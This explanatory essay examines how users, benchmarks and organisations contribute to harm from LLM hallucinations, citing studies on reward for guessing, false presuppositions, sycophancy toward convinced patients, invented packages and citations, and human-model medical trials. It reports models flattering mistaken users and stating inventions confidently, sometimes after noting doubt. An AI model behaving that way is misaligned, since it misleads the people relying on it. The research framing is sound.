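# Human and organisational causes of harm from AI hallucination

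## What does it mean to say that hallucination has human and organisational causes?

Large language models (LLMs), which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and most writing assistants, produce text by predicting what comes next. They sometimes produce fluent but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. How often this happens depends partly on how developers build and train the model and partly on the people who ask it questions. The damage depends on what those people and their employers do with the answers.

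Suppose an LLM summarises a supplier's contract and writes that either party may cancel on 30 days' notice, when the contract requires 90. At one company, an analyst pastes the summary into meeting notes, and the lawyer who negotiated the contract has it open at the meeting and corrects the number. At another company, the same sentence goes into a spreadsheet of deadlines, nobody opens the contract again, and the company sends its cancellation letter two months late. The contract renews, and the company pays for another year of a service it no longer wants.

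Both companies received the same error from the same software, but only one lost money. It therefore helps to separate why a wrong output occurs from why it does damage. People play a part in both. The analyst may have contributed to the error by asking a vague question or pasting in only half the contract. Whether the error does damage depends partly on whether anyone reopens the contract before the letter goes out, which can't be determined from facts about the model.

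### What counts as a hallucination

From here on, "hallucination" means output that is false or unsupported but presented as fact. This excludes short stories and hedged answers such as "possibly 30 days, but check the contract". A claim is unsupported if nothing in the material the model had to work from supports it, even if it happens to be true.

Other papers define hallucination differently. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a plausible falsehood and notes a common alternative, output with no grounding in the training data or the prompt. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) separates intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the input, from extrinsic ones, which conflict with the training data or with reality. If a news article reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the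 first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and the summary says the agency rejected it, the error is intrinsic. Cossio also distinguishes factuality, whether the output is true, from faithfulness, whether it sticks to the input. A summary of a patient's record that adds a correct fact from a textbook is factual but unfaithful, and a hospital that wants only the record's contents will count the addition as an error. An error rate therefore depends in part on what the organisation asked for, and two published rates may measure different things.

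Whether hallucination is inevitable also depends on the definition. Cossio relays a proof that every computable LLM must hallucinate. The proof assigns exactly one correct output to each possible input, and chooses those outputs so that at least one differs from the model's. By that standard, "I don't know" is also a hallucination, because it is not the one correct output. Kalai and colleagues offer a counterexample. Their system has a fixed database of questions and answers, plus a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. It would never state a falsehood, but it would be useless for most of what people want from a chatbot. If a refusal is not a hallucination, designers can lower the error rate by having the model answer fewer questions.

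### An accounting formula for harm

The rest of the subject is easier to follow with some bookkeeping:

expected harm = N × p × (1 − d) × L

N is the number of outputs that people use. The error rate, p, is the share of those outputs that are wrong. The detection rate, d, is the share of wrong outputs that someone catches before anyone acts on them, so (1 − d) is the share not caught in time. L measures error impact, the average loss from each wrong output that someone acts on.

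Users and organisations have a hand in all four terms.

| Term | What users do | What organisations do |
|---|---|---|
| N, outputs used | Decide which tasks to give the model and which answers to keep | Buy the tool, set output targets, connect it to other software |
| p, error rate | Word the request, supply or leave out documents | Choose the model and its settings, give it access to sources |
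| d, detection rate | Check the answer against a source, or skip the check | Appoint reviewers, allow time for review, make someone responsible |
| L, loss per error | Act in ways they can or cannot undo | Decide how close the output sits to a payment, a treatment or a court filing |

The checking in the third row means verification, which is comparing an output with a source or evidence independent of the model that produced it. Asking the same chatbot whether it is sure does not count. On the last row, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed successor to their preprint, that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator. The model may be equally wrong in both cases, but the harm depends on where its output is used.

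Suppose a firm uses 1,000 memos written by an LLM, and 40 of them (4%) contain a serious error. Reviewers catch 75% of the bad memos, which leaves 10. Each of those costs $5,000, so the expected harm is $50,000. The firm then buys a better model, and the error rate halves to 2%, or 20 bad memos. But the reviewers have relaxed and now catch only 50%. Ten bad memos still get through, so the expected harm is still $50,000.

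If reviewers had kept catching the same share of errors, the new model would have cut the harm to $25,000. The firm paid for that improvement and then lost it by reviewing less, probably without anyone deciding to. There is evidence that people check less as a system becomes more reliable, and some relaxation is reasonable because detection is worth less when errors are rarer. Each percentage point of detection is worth $2,000 to this firm at an error rate of 4%, and $1,000 at 2%. The gain disappears entirely only when the share of errors that gets through doubles, offsetting the halved error rate.

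In this formula, L has to be the average over the errors that escape review, which may not resemble the errors that reviewers catch. If reviewers mostly catch glaring mistakes with small consequences, a high detection rate will make the process look safer than it is. An average also hides the difference between ten losses of $5,000 and one loss of $50,000, which matters a good deal to a small firm. The formula counts only gross harm, so it leaves out the cost of checking, the value of the 960 memos that were fine, and the mistakes that staff would have made writing the memos themselves.

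### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Whether people detect a hallucination depends heavily on how far they trust the system. In a 2004 review of research on trust in automation, John Lee and Katrina See described calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust and the automation's capabilities. A single level of trust in an LLM cannot be well calibrated for every task, because the same model may be nearly perfect on national capitals and poor on the birthdays of obscure people.

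Trust is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour. Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it, since someone with a deadline in ten minutes may accept a memo they doubt. Overreliance does not always show bad calibration either. An unchecked memo from the firm's first model carries an expected loss of $200 (4% of $5,000). If a thorough check costs $300 of a lawyer's time, a manager who knows the exact error rate might still accept memos unchecked, and some of them would be wrong.

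Automation bias is the more specific tendency to follow an automated suggestion without giving due weight to contrary evidence. Researchers first studied it largely in aviation, and they distinguish two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong suggestion despite other information. For example, the manager goes with the summary's 30 days even though the contract on the desk shows 90. In an error of omission, the system fails to flag a problem and the person, who has stopped looking, misses it too. This can happen when a contract summary leaves out a penalty clause.

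Overreliance lowers d. The formula leaves out underreliance because it counts only the losses from wrong memos, not those from discarding correct ones. A reviewer who rejects everything has a detection rate of 100% but makes the tool worthless. So a high d doesn't show good judgement unless someone also counts the correct answers that people discarded.

### Why models guess

Some human causes affect p long before a user types anything. The best-known account of these is a 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Its two parts correspond to two stages in making a model.

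In the first stage, pretraining, developers fit the model to a very large body of text. A model can learn spelling and grammar well because they follow patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows none. If the training text contains that birthday rarely or never, a model that fits the text well will still assign probability to many plausible dates. The preprint compares generating statements with a yes/no test of whether a statement is valid, and proves that a model's rate of generating errors is at least roughly twice its rate of misclassification on that test. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least about the fraction of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The result holds even if the training text contains no errors.

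"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, who co-wrote the paper, but only if it knew it. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

Pretraining explains where such errors come from, but not why they survive the further training that developers carry out partly to remove them. Kalai and colleagues blame the benchmarks, the standard question sets on which developers compare models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore always scores better on average than admitting ignorance, since even an answer with a 10% chance of being right is worth a tenth of a point on average. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and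 the tenth gave partial credit at best. In the later article, Kalai and colleagues show the effect on rankings. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini gets more than three-quarters of its answers wrong and GPT-5-mini, which often declines to answer, makes far fewer errors.

The cause is organisational in the sense that people wrote those scoring rules, and people at AI companies use the scores to choose what to train and release. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the preprint, says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but that most of them encourage guessing. This weaker claim fits the evidence better than a claim of direct causation. The preprint shows that the incentive exists and is widespread, but it does not compare models trained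 under different scoring rules, so it does not show how much of today's error rate better tests would eliminate.

As a remedy, they propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a wrong answer loses k points, a right one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0, then a model with probability q of being right has an expected score of q − k(1 − q) from answering, which is above zero only when q exceeds k/(1 + k). A penalty of 1 makes it worth answering above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. (The preprint mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold; the later article has 3.) They want these stated penalties in the mainstream benchmarks, because developers can ignore a separate hallucination test while competing on everything else.

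To test whether scoring could change which model looks better, Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA on four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They added a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. The safeguard lowered Gemini's accuracy from 71% to 61%, but with one point off for each wrong answer, its score on the same responses rose from 0.43 to 0.52. Together, these figures imply that wrong answers fell from about 28% of questions to about 9%. A company choosing on accuracy would therefore have rejected the version that made a third as many errors. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero, where the researchers changed it to pick the better of the two answers. Without the safeguard, at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models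 scored below the zero they would have received for refusing every question.

This is good evidence that accuracy scoring hides useful improvements, but weaker evidence that new scoring would help people in ordinary use. The paper concedes that users rarely state a confidence threshold in their prompts, and a model that behaves well when told the penalty may still guess when no penalty is mentioned. Training models to respond to stated thresholds has also proved harder than expected from the algebra. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt in which researchers reported that their method failed to learn distinct behaviour at different thresholds, and proposes a new method. *I-CALM* (2026) instead states the payoffs in the prompt of a model already in service, without changing the model. A firm could then act on p without waiting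 for the leaderboards to change.

The firm may be the right party to set the penalty for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues write that the ideal penalty might reflect likely real-world harm, but that this is impractical because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the user group. A benchmark writer cannot know how much harm an error in a memo about a supplier's contract would do, but the company that would miss a deadline because of it has a fair idea.

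### Supply and demand

Kalai and colleagues discuss how errors are produced but say little about what readers do with them. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy*, a commentary in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, tries to cover both. Shao borrows a distinction from communication research between supply, which is how messages come about, and demand, which is how people interpret and react to them. In one of the cases behind the essay, from February 2025, Google's AI Overview cited as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers. Nobody at Google meant to deceive anyone, so remedies that assume an intent to deceive do not fit well.

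On the supply side, Shao lists questions with no settled answer, gaps and biases in training data, the opacity of training, and weak gatekeeping, where filters and checks fail to stop false outputs before they reach the public. The demand side consists of institutions, groups and individuals, whose habits of trust differ. Fluency and a confident tone may make hallucinations persuasive, though Shao calls this speculative and asks for experiments.

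Shao's division between supply and demand does not match the division between machine and human, or between p and d. Gatekeeping is on the supply side, but Shao attributes its weakness partly to budgets and sheer volume, which are managers' problems and affect d. Vague, under-specified or conflicting prompts are on the demand side, but they raise p, the likelihood of a false output. Shao acknowledges in the conclusion that the two categories may overlap in practice, especially when users and AI "co-produce" a hallucination through the exchange of prompt and response, and describes the whole scheme as provisional. The framework is useful as a checklist of places to look, but it includes no data on how much each place contributes, and the overlap suggests that a neat division may not exist.

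### Why the blame does not divide into shares

When causes interact, a claim such as "a third of hallucinations are user error" has no definite meaning. Managers would like to divide hallucinations by cause in this way, because the resulting figure sounds like something an audit could establish and they could use it to set a training budget.

Suppose a firm's chatbot makes 30 errors. Ten of them would have occurred however the user phrased the question. The other 20 occurred because the question was vague and the model guessed at its meaning when it could have asked. Clear questions would have prevented those 20, or 67% of the total. A model that asked or declined whenever it was unsure would have prevented all 30, or 100%. The two percentages add up to 167% because each of the 20 errors needed both causes. Removing either cause would have prevented those errors, so they are counted in both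 percentages.

Making the shares add up to 100% requires a rule for assigning the 20 shared errors. Crediting the clear questions first attributes 20 of the 30 errors (67%) to users and 10 to the model. Crediting the better model first attributes all 30 to the model and none to users. Splitting the shared errors evenly attributes 10 (33%) to users, which is the "third" in the claim. The chat logs give no reason to prefer one rule, so a percentage cannot settle the dispute over blaming users.

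In *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen (2025) made a serious attempt to apportion causes, using GPT-4, LLaMA 2, DeepSeek and other models that are now old. They defined prompt sensitivity as the average distance of a model's hallucination rate from its own mean as the style of prompt changes, and model variability as the same quantity across models with the prompt held fixed. They labelled high sensitivity with low variability "prompt-dominant" and the reverse "model-dominant". They also needed a "mixed-origin" category for cases high on both, and they write that a single error may come from a combination of unclear prompting, the model's architecture and its training data.

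The two numbers measure how much hallucination rates vary, but not how much of the hallucination each cause accounts for. The cut-offs between high and low are the medians of the observed values (0.079 for prompts, 0.057 for models), so the labels depend on which other models were in the comparison. If every model repeated the same popular misconception under every style of prompt, both measures would be zero and the error would be labelled "unclassified", even though it would clearly be a fault in the models.

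We can still work out how many errors a particular change would prevent, or how much money it would save, if everything else stayed the same. A course on writing clear questions could prevent up to 20 of the 30 chatbot errors. If the firm first installed a model that requests clarification when it is uncertain, the same course would prevent none. Similarly, either a model that made no errors or reviewers who caught every error would have saved the full $50,000 lost on the memos.

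## Does the wording of a question change how often the model is wrong?

Rewording a question can only help if the model is able to produce the right answer. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tested for this by asking a model each question in 30 paraphrases that added no hints, and by varying the instructions and settings. They called an error a semantic illusion if the original answer was wrong but some other version produced the right one, and a confabulation if every version produced a confident wrong answer. Better wording might have prevented a semantic illusion, but correcting a confabulation probably requires information from outside the model.

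In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model consistently answered correctly when asked directly. They then got wrong answers to some of those questions by using other prompts with the same meaning. They tested three small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is a rough measure of its size).

Some errors depend on wording, but rewording at random is a poor way to fix them. For the median semantic illusion, Kim and colleagues found that only 17% of paraphrases got the right answer from a Gemma model, and 13% from a Llama model. A user who doesn't know what was wrong with their first phrasing will usually get another wrong answer if they try one new phrasing.

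### Building a false claim into the question

A false presupposition is an untrue assumption built into a question. An analyst might ask, "Which clause lets us cancel on 30 days' notice?" when the contract requires 90. The question calls for a clause, but any clause the model gives as the answer will be wrong. To be right, the model has to correct the assumption, which the analyst did not ask about.

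People make the same mistake. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the ark was Noah's. Kim and colleagues took the term "semantic illusion" from research on this example.

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, measured the effect in Minerva-7B, a model trained from scratch on Italian and English text. They took 25 facts and put a falsehood about each into five kinds of prompt. One kind presupposed the falsehood, as in "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" The other four asserted it, for instance by citing an invented source or claiming that everyone agrees, and then asked for the truth. The model answered as if the falsehood were true on 18 of the 25 facts when the prompt presupposed it, and on between one and four when the prompt asserted it.

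In 25 of the 29 errors across all five kinds of prompt, the researchers found the correct name among the top candidates in the model's later layers, so missing knowledge does not explain most of these errors. When they suppressed the internal signal for the false name, the model gave the correct name in 11 of those 25 cases, compared with none when they suppressed a random signal of the same size.

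The experiment may have changed both how the falsehood appears and whether the prompt asks for the fact. Davide and Collovà write that the final question is identical across the five kinds of prompt, but they also write that the presupposing prompt asks about something else, as the London example does. The scoring categories cover answers that state the truth and answers that state the falsehood, so it is a little unclear where a reply that gives London's population and ignores the remark about France would fit. Minerva-7B is also tiny by the standards of 2026, so there is little reason to expect a leading chatbot to fail on 18 facts out of 25.

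Asking about the premise separately ("What notice period does the contract require?") works for an analyst who doubts the 30 days, but it does little for one who is sure of them and so sees no premise to check.

### Telling the model what you believe

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what the user appears to believe or want. A user might invite it by writing, "I'm sure my leg pain is a slipped disc, and lifting boxes made it worse. You agree, don't you?" Developers train models partly on data about which answers people prefer. Davide and Collovà cite work by Sharma and colleagues that traces sycophancy to this data. If people prefer answers that agree with them, training will reward agreement.

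In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) simulated patients who arrive with a diagnosis in mind. They tested six models on 1,273 multiple-choice cases from a US medical licensing exam dataset, under three conditions. In the first, the model answered the exam question directly. In the second, it interviewed a neutral patient, played by another model, for three rounds and then chose an answer. In the third, the patient believed one of the wrong options, stressed the symptoms that fitted it and played down the rest, without leaving anything out.

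When the model interviewed a neutral patient instead of answering the plain exam question, its accuracy changed by at most 6 percentage points. Accuracy fell much more with the convinced patient.

| Model | Accuracy, neutral patient | Accuracy, convinced patient | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 22.0 |
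| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 19.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 39.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 25.8 |

Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance. But 81% of its errors matched the patient's belief, so it chose the patient's wrong diagnosis in about 61% of all cases. With a neutral patient, its total error rate was only 36%.

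The evidence of agreement is weaker for the better models. Of Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors, 47% matched the patient's belief, and Zuo and colleagues compare this with the one-third expected by chance across three wrong options. But they deliberately gave the patient the most tempting wrong option, which would account for more than a third of a model's errors even if the patient had no opinion. The right comparison is with the share of errors that match that same option when the patient is neutral. This problem does not affect the falls in accuracy.

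Sycophancy in the strict sense does not explain all of the fall. The patient slanted the story as well as stating a belief, and a human doctor who heard the slanted story might also go wrong. Zuo and colleagues attribute the result mainly to a framing effect that sycophancy may amplify. They also call their unwavering patient a stress test that may overstate the effect in ordinary consultations.

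Zuo and colleagues then had the original model interview the patient and o1-mini, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, make the diagnosis from the transcript. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as interviewer, accuracy with convinced patients rose from 25.0% to 63.7%. They count this as recovering 99% of the loss, but much of the gain comes from o1-mini being better at the exam. Accuracy with neutral patients also rose, to 78.5%, which left a gap of 14.8 points between neutral and convinced patients. With GPT-4o as interviewer, having o1-mini make the diagnosis widened this gap from 8.5 points to 12.4. When o1-mini both interviewed and diagnosed, the gap was only about 2 points. This suggests that some of the harm happens during the interview, where a weaker model's replies may reinforce the patient's story before the second model sees it.

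For the patient, the safer prompt describes the symptoms and asks what could cause them, leaving the slipped disc out.

### Leaving out a detail the answer depends on

If a manager asks "What's the notice period?" without saying which contract, the question has many possible answers. The model can ask which contract the manager means or pick one. If it picks one, the reply may look just like an answer to a complete question.

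In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this omission. They put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download), once in full and once without naming the person or thing the question was about. For example, they shortened a question about which tribe Geronimo was a chief of to "Of which tribe was this chief?"

| Outcome, share of all questions | Complete question | Key detail removed |
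|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Request for clarification, or refusal | 1.7% | 33.7% |

The models' error rate on the questions they attempted rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. Attempting different questions does not explain the rise, because in the 469 cases where a model answered both versions of a question, its answer went from right to wrong 97 times and from wrong to right 20 times.

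Yet the number of wrong answers per 100 questions barely changed, and even fell slightly, because the rise in p and the fall in N in the harm formula roughly cancelled out. Leaving out the detail mainly reduced the number of right answers, by 28 per 100 questions. On these figures, a manager who learns to name the contract will get far more use out of the model, but not noticeably fewer wrong answers.

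The measured effect of the omission depends heavily on scoring. The two raters at first counted most requests for clarification as errors, and they agreed closely with each other. Sadi and colleagues noticed this and relabelled 238 replies to the shortened questions. Without the correction, the count of wrong answers to those questions would have roughly doubled. The scoring also counts as errors some reasonable answers to a question that nobody could answer with confidence. "Sioux" would be right if the chief were Sitting Bull, but it is marked wrong because the answer key is based on Geronimo.

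The models could have dealt with this by stating whom they assumed the question was about, but they gave readers almost no sign that they had filled a gap. Only 27 of the 471 answers to shortened questions (5.7%) named the assumed subject or mentioned the missing context. Wrong answers to shortened questions included a hedge such as "I think" 27% of the time, compared with 22% for wrong answers to complete questions, a difference too small to rule out chance.

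The experiment removed the subject of the question entirely, a cruder omission than most users make. Sadi and colleagues cite an analysis by Watson and colleagues of 369,837 real queries, in which hallucination was more common when details were missing. That analysis is observational, so harder topics might explain some of the link.

### Asking for support that may not exist

If a lawyer types, "Find me a case holding that a verbal promise overrides a written notice period", and no such case exists, the only correct answer is to say so. Any citation the model gives for such a case, with party names and a volume number, will be invented.

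Bush (2026) writes in a footnote to *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tenn*, a ruling of the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, that AI hallucinations are more likely when little or no authority fits the request, such as when a lawyer wants a citation for an unsupported principle of law. The footnote offers no data. It quotes a California appeals court, which was quoting a bankruptcy court in South Carolina, so it is better read as a view that several judges share than as three separate findings. It also isn't a finding about the two lawyers the court sanctioned for fake citations and misrepresentations. LawSites' *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) points out that the court did not expressly find that AI had produced their citations.

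The judges' reasoning implies that lawyers have more reason to ask a chatbot for help when their argument is weak, which is also when real authority is least likely to exist. A lawyer with a strong argument can usually cite a well-known case from memory.

Software offers a better test, because researchers can check whether a thing exists. For *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 programming requests that no one could satisfy. Some were for mathematically impossible algorithms, and others were for packages (ready-made code) that nobody had published. They also wrote 91 solvable requests, each a small edit of an impossible one, and gave all 361 requests to 17 open-weight models. An AI judge scored the 6,137 responses and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 138.

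The models invented something in 54% of their responses to impossible requests and refused in 31%. On the solvable versions, they invented something in 5% and wrongly refused once in 1,547 responses. Changing a few words so that the request had a real answer cut invention by about 90%, but those words changed what the request asked for as well as how it was phrased.

Models were wrong most often when a request sounded plausible. They invented code for 94% of requests that named a package that doesn't exist on npm, the main registry for JavaScript, but for only 14% of those that misspelled a real package's name. One request was for help with "dotenv-vault-lite", which does not exist, and 16 of the 17 models answered as if it did. The largest gave installation instructions and a security tip. An attacker can publish malicious code under a name that models tend to invent and wait for someone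 to install it.

A programmer can look the name up in the registry before asking. The lawyer can ask, "Is there any authority for this principle, and what contradicts it?" This allows the model to answer "no", though the lawyer still needs to check any case it names.

### Making the request sound like routine work

Dasu and colleagues also put each request into one of ten standard phrasings, or frames. The table shows how often the models invented something when the request was impossible.

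| Frame | Share invented |
|---|---|
| "For our internal docs, write a short … example" | 64% |
| "We're modernizing a service and need to …" | 63% |
| "Here's a task: … Write the implementation." | 61% |
| Bare command | 58% |
| "My tech lead asked me to …" | 56% |
| "I'm on a deadline and need to …" | 52% |
| "Let's pair on this: … You drive." | 50% |
| "How can I …? Minimal working example." | 49% |
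| "Quick question, how do I …? A short snippet is fine." | 44% |
| "I'm learning C++ and want to …" | 43% |

The model was wrong most often when a request sounded like approved, routine work, and least often when it sounded like a question from a curious person. Requests involving deadlines or bosses fell in between, so social pressure does not seem to be the main factor. If the pattern is real, it matters to organisations, because software that turns work tickets into prompts will tend to produce the routine-sounding requests that the model gets wrong most often.

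The effect of wording is less certain than Dasu and colleagues suggest when they claim that "phrasing alone" moves the rate by 21 points. Each request appeared in only one frame, so the 64% and the 43% come from different requests, with between 21 and 32 per frame. The documentation frame may have been given harder requests by chance. The order of the frames stayed the same after adjusting for the type of request, which makes this explanation less likely, but requests of the same type still differ. The 95% interval for the gap runs from 8 to 34 points. Testing every request in all ten frames would show whether the wording causes the gap.

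In the benchmark, the identity of the prompt explained 34% of the variance in outcomes and the identity of the model only 15%. Each "prompt" is a different request, so the 34% includes the difference between asking for an imaginary package and misspelling a real one. Rewording a fixed request might account for a small part of it. These figures therefore don't show that wording matters twice as much as the choice of model. The 34% also depends on what was selected for testing, as did the labels "prompt-dominant" and "model-dominant" that Anh-Hoang and colleagues gave to errors. With seventeen models of similar quality, the model's share would have been smaller and the prompt's share would have looked more important, without any change in how people ask.

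The 34% does show that nearly all the models go wrong on some of the same requests. Of the 270 requests, 33 drew wrong answers from at least 16 of the 17 models. For those requests, a firm would gain little by switching to another of these models.

### Demanding a short or definite answer

When a question demands a yes or no, either answer will mislead if the true answer is conditional. For example, if a contract allows cancellation on 30 days' notice only after the supplier has missed a delivery, both "yes" and "no" are misleading answers to "Yes or no: can we cancel on 30 days' notice?" Even when the true answer is a simple yes or no, the model may give the wrong one where it might otherwise have expressed doubt.

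Of these habits, asking for a short answer has the least evidence of causing errors. Zuo and colleagues made every model finish with a single letter and no explanation, so a model had to give a diagnosis even if it was still unsure. They did this for both neutral and convinced patients, so their results can't show how many errors the format itself caused. The results from the code benchmark don't suggest that brevity causes errors either. The documentation frame asked for a short example and had the highest rate of invention, while the "quick question" frame said a short snippet was fine and had nearly the lowest.

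In the code benchmark, the median refusal was longer than the median confident invention, at 2,953 characters against 2,239. This is indirect evidence that a tight word limit may work against the better answer, since explaining why something can't be done takes more room than pretending it can. Some models also write out long reasoning before they reply, and the operator's limit on output can cut them off. MiniMax-M2.7 ran out of room on ten prompts, nine of which counted as failures to answer. When Dasu and colleagues ran these again, six of the nine became refusals, so the limit had hidden correct behaviour from the user.

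### Do the effects hold in the models of 2026?

Neither Dasu and colleagues nor Sadi and colleagues tested closed models, and the closed models in the patient simulation date from 2024. Any estimate of the size of these effects in the leading commercial systems of 2026 is therefore an extrapolation, and the expected direction of change is not the same for every habit.

Agreement with a mistaken user seems the effect most likely to have shrunk. In the patient simulation, the two strongest conversational models lost 7 to 9 points, the weakest lost 39, and o1-mini lost about 2. Newer models that reason before answering may do at least as well, but most users will give them less to reason with than an exam question does.

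Getting models to stop inventing things that do not exist has been harder. In the code benchmark, the rate on theoretical impossibilities fell from 84% in the smallest models to 32% in the largest, but on plausible but nonexistent packages and features it fell only from 88% to 61%. A model can work out that an algorithm is impossible from mathematics it has learned, but it cannot tell by reasoning whether somebody has published a package called "dotenv-vault-lite". It needs to check the registry. The benchmark gave the models no such access, so a coding assistant that checks names as it works could do much better with the same model.

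Even so, the five models released in 2026 did better, inventing something on 23% to 51% of the impossible requests, compared with 66% and 90% for the two from 2023. The best of the 2026 models, MiniMax-M3, still invented something for half the requests for nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages.

Sadi and colleagues tested five fairly recent models on questions with a missing detail. All five asked for clarification at about the same rate, between 32% and 36%, but their error rates on attempted answers differed more. Removing the detail raised the error rate from 38.6% to 50.0% for Gemma 4 31B, but only from 40.7% to 43.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. Sadi and colleagues had turned reasoning off or down to its lowest setting, which may have made the models less likely to detect that something was missing.

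### Does it help to ask the model to admit doubt?

People often advise adding a sentence such as "If you are unsure, say so" to a question. Kim and colleagues tested a version of this, "If uncertain, say: I don't know", as one of their conditions. Under their definitions, a model's error doesn't count as a hallucination if the model never answers the question correctly but admits doubt under at least one condition. The model has only replaced a wrong answer with a refusal, but that is still an improvement if the user then looks the answer up.

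The answer-twice safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tried on Gemini 3 Pro turned about 19 wrong answers per 100 questions into refusals, but also 10 right ones. That is worthwhile when a wrong answer could do real harm, as with a contract deadline, but perhaps not when a wrong answer matters little.

How good the trade is depends on how well a model's expressed doubts match its wrong answers. The hedges that models add without prompting are a weak guide to which answers are wrong. In the experiment by Sadi and colleagues, 64% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40% of unhedged ones. Discarding every hedged answer would have removed about 200 of the 1,169 answers, including some 72 correct ones, and lowered the error rate from 44% to 40%. An explicit instruction might produce doubts that match the errors more closely.

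In 19% of the inventions in the code benchmark, the model noted that the package might not exist or the task might be impossible, but wrote the code anyway. The share was 29% among the three models that invented least. In these cases, the model already does what the instruction "say if you are unsure" tells it to do. Dasu and colleagues suggest that tools ask the model whether the task is possible before asking for the code, or withhold the code when the model has expressed doubt about it.

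The models in the patient simulation had to choose a lettered answer and could not refuse, so any gain from a better prompt came from correcting wrong answers. An instruction to consider all relevant medical aspects raised accuracy with convinced patients in all six models, by 2.5 to 5.5 points. For GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, this was about half of the accuracy they had lost to the patient's conviction. Warning the model to look out for the patient's bias raised accuracy in four models and lowered it in two. Telling it to separate objective facts from the patient's opinions before deciding lowered accuracy in four of the six, by up to 7 points. Someone writing prompts for a clinic could not have predicted these effects from reading the instructions and would have had to test them.

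When a prompt invites the model to express uncertainty, the errors that remain are the ones it states with confidence. Kim and colleagues report that methods for detecting hallucinations have particular trouble with confabulations under such prompts. A user who has just seen the model say "I don't know" three times may assume it knows the fourth answer because that answer has no caveat.

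## Why do people do worse with a model than the model does alone?

In the experiments described so far, researchers wrote nearly all the prompts and scored only the model's reply. In everyday use, someone without the researchers' preparation decides what to type, reads the reply and acts on it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this whole sequence with people who had to judge a medical problem. On their own, the models almost always named a relevant illness. People who used the same models were worse at identifying the illness than people who used other sources, mostly online search, and no better at choosing the right course of action.

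### How the experiment worked

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about ordinary situations, such as a student who gets a severe headache at the cinema. They revised each one until they agreed on the best course of action, which could be self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the agreed answers, listed the conditions each scenario might indicate. The scenarios included irrelevant details so that participants had to work out which facts mattered.

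Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK each worked through up to two scenarios as if they were the patient. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups chatted with an LLM, one with OpenAI's GPT-4o, one with Meta's Llama 3 and one with Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group could use any method they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 responses.

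Every participant chose a course of action and named the conditions behind the choice. Bean and colleagues counted the conditions as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list. They also gave each model the scenarios and both questions directly, 60 times per scenario, to see how it did without a user.

### Where the right answer disappeared

| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Named one in conversation with a user | Chose the right course of action, working alone |
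|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they worked alone and in about 69% of conversations with users. Fewer than 34.5% of the users' final answers named one. The rate therefore fell by about 26 percentage points between the models working alone and the conversations, and by at least another 34 between the conversations and the final answers. When a model suggested a relevant condition, users included it in their final answer at most about half the time.

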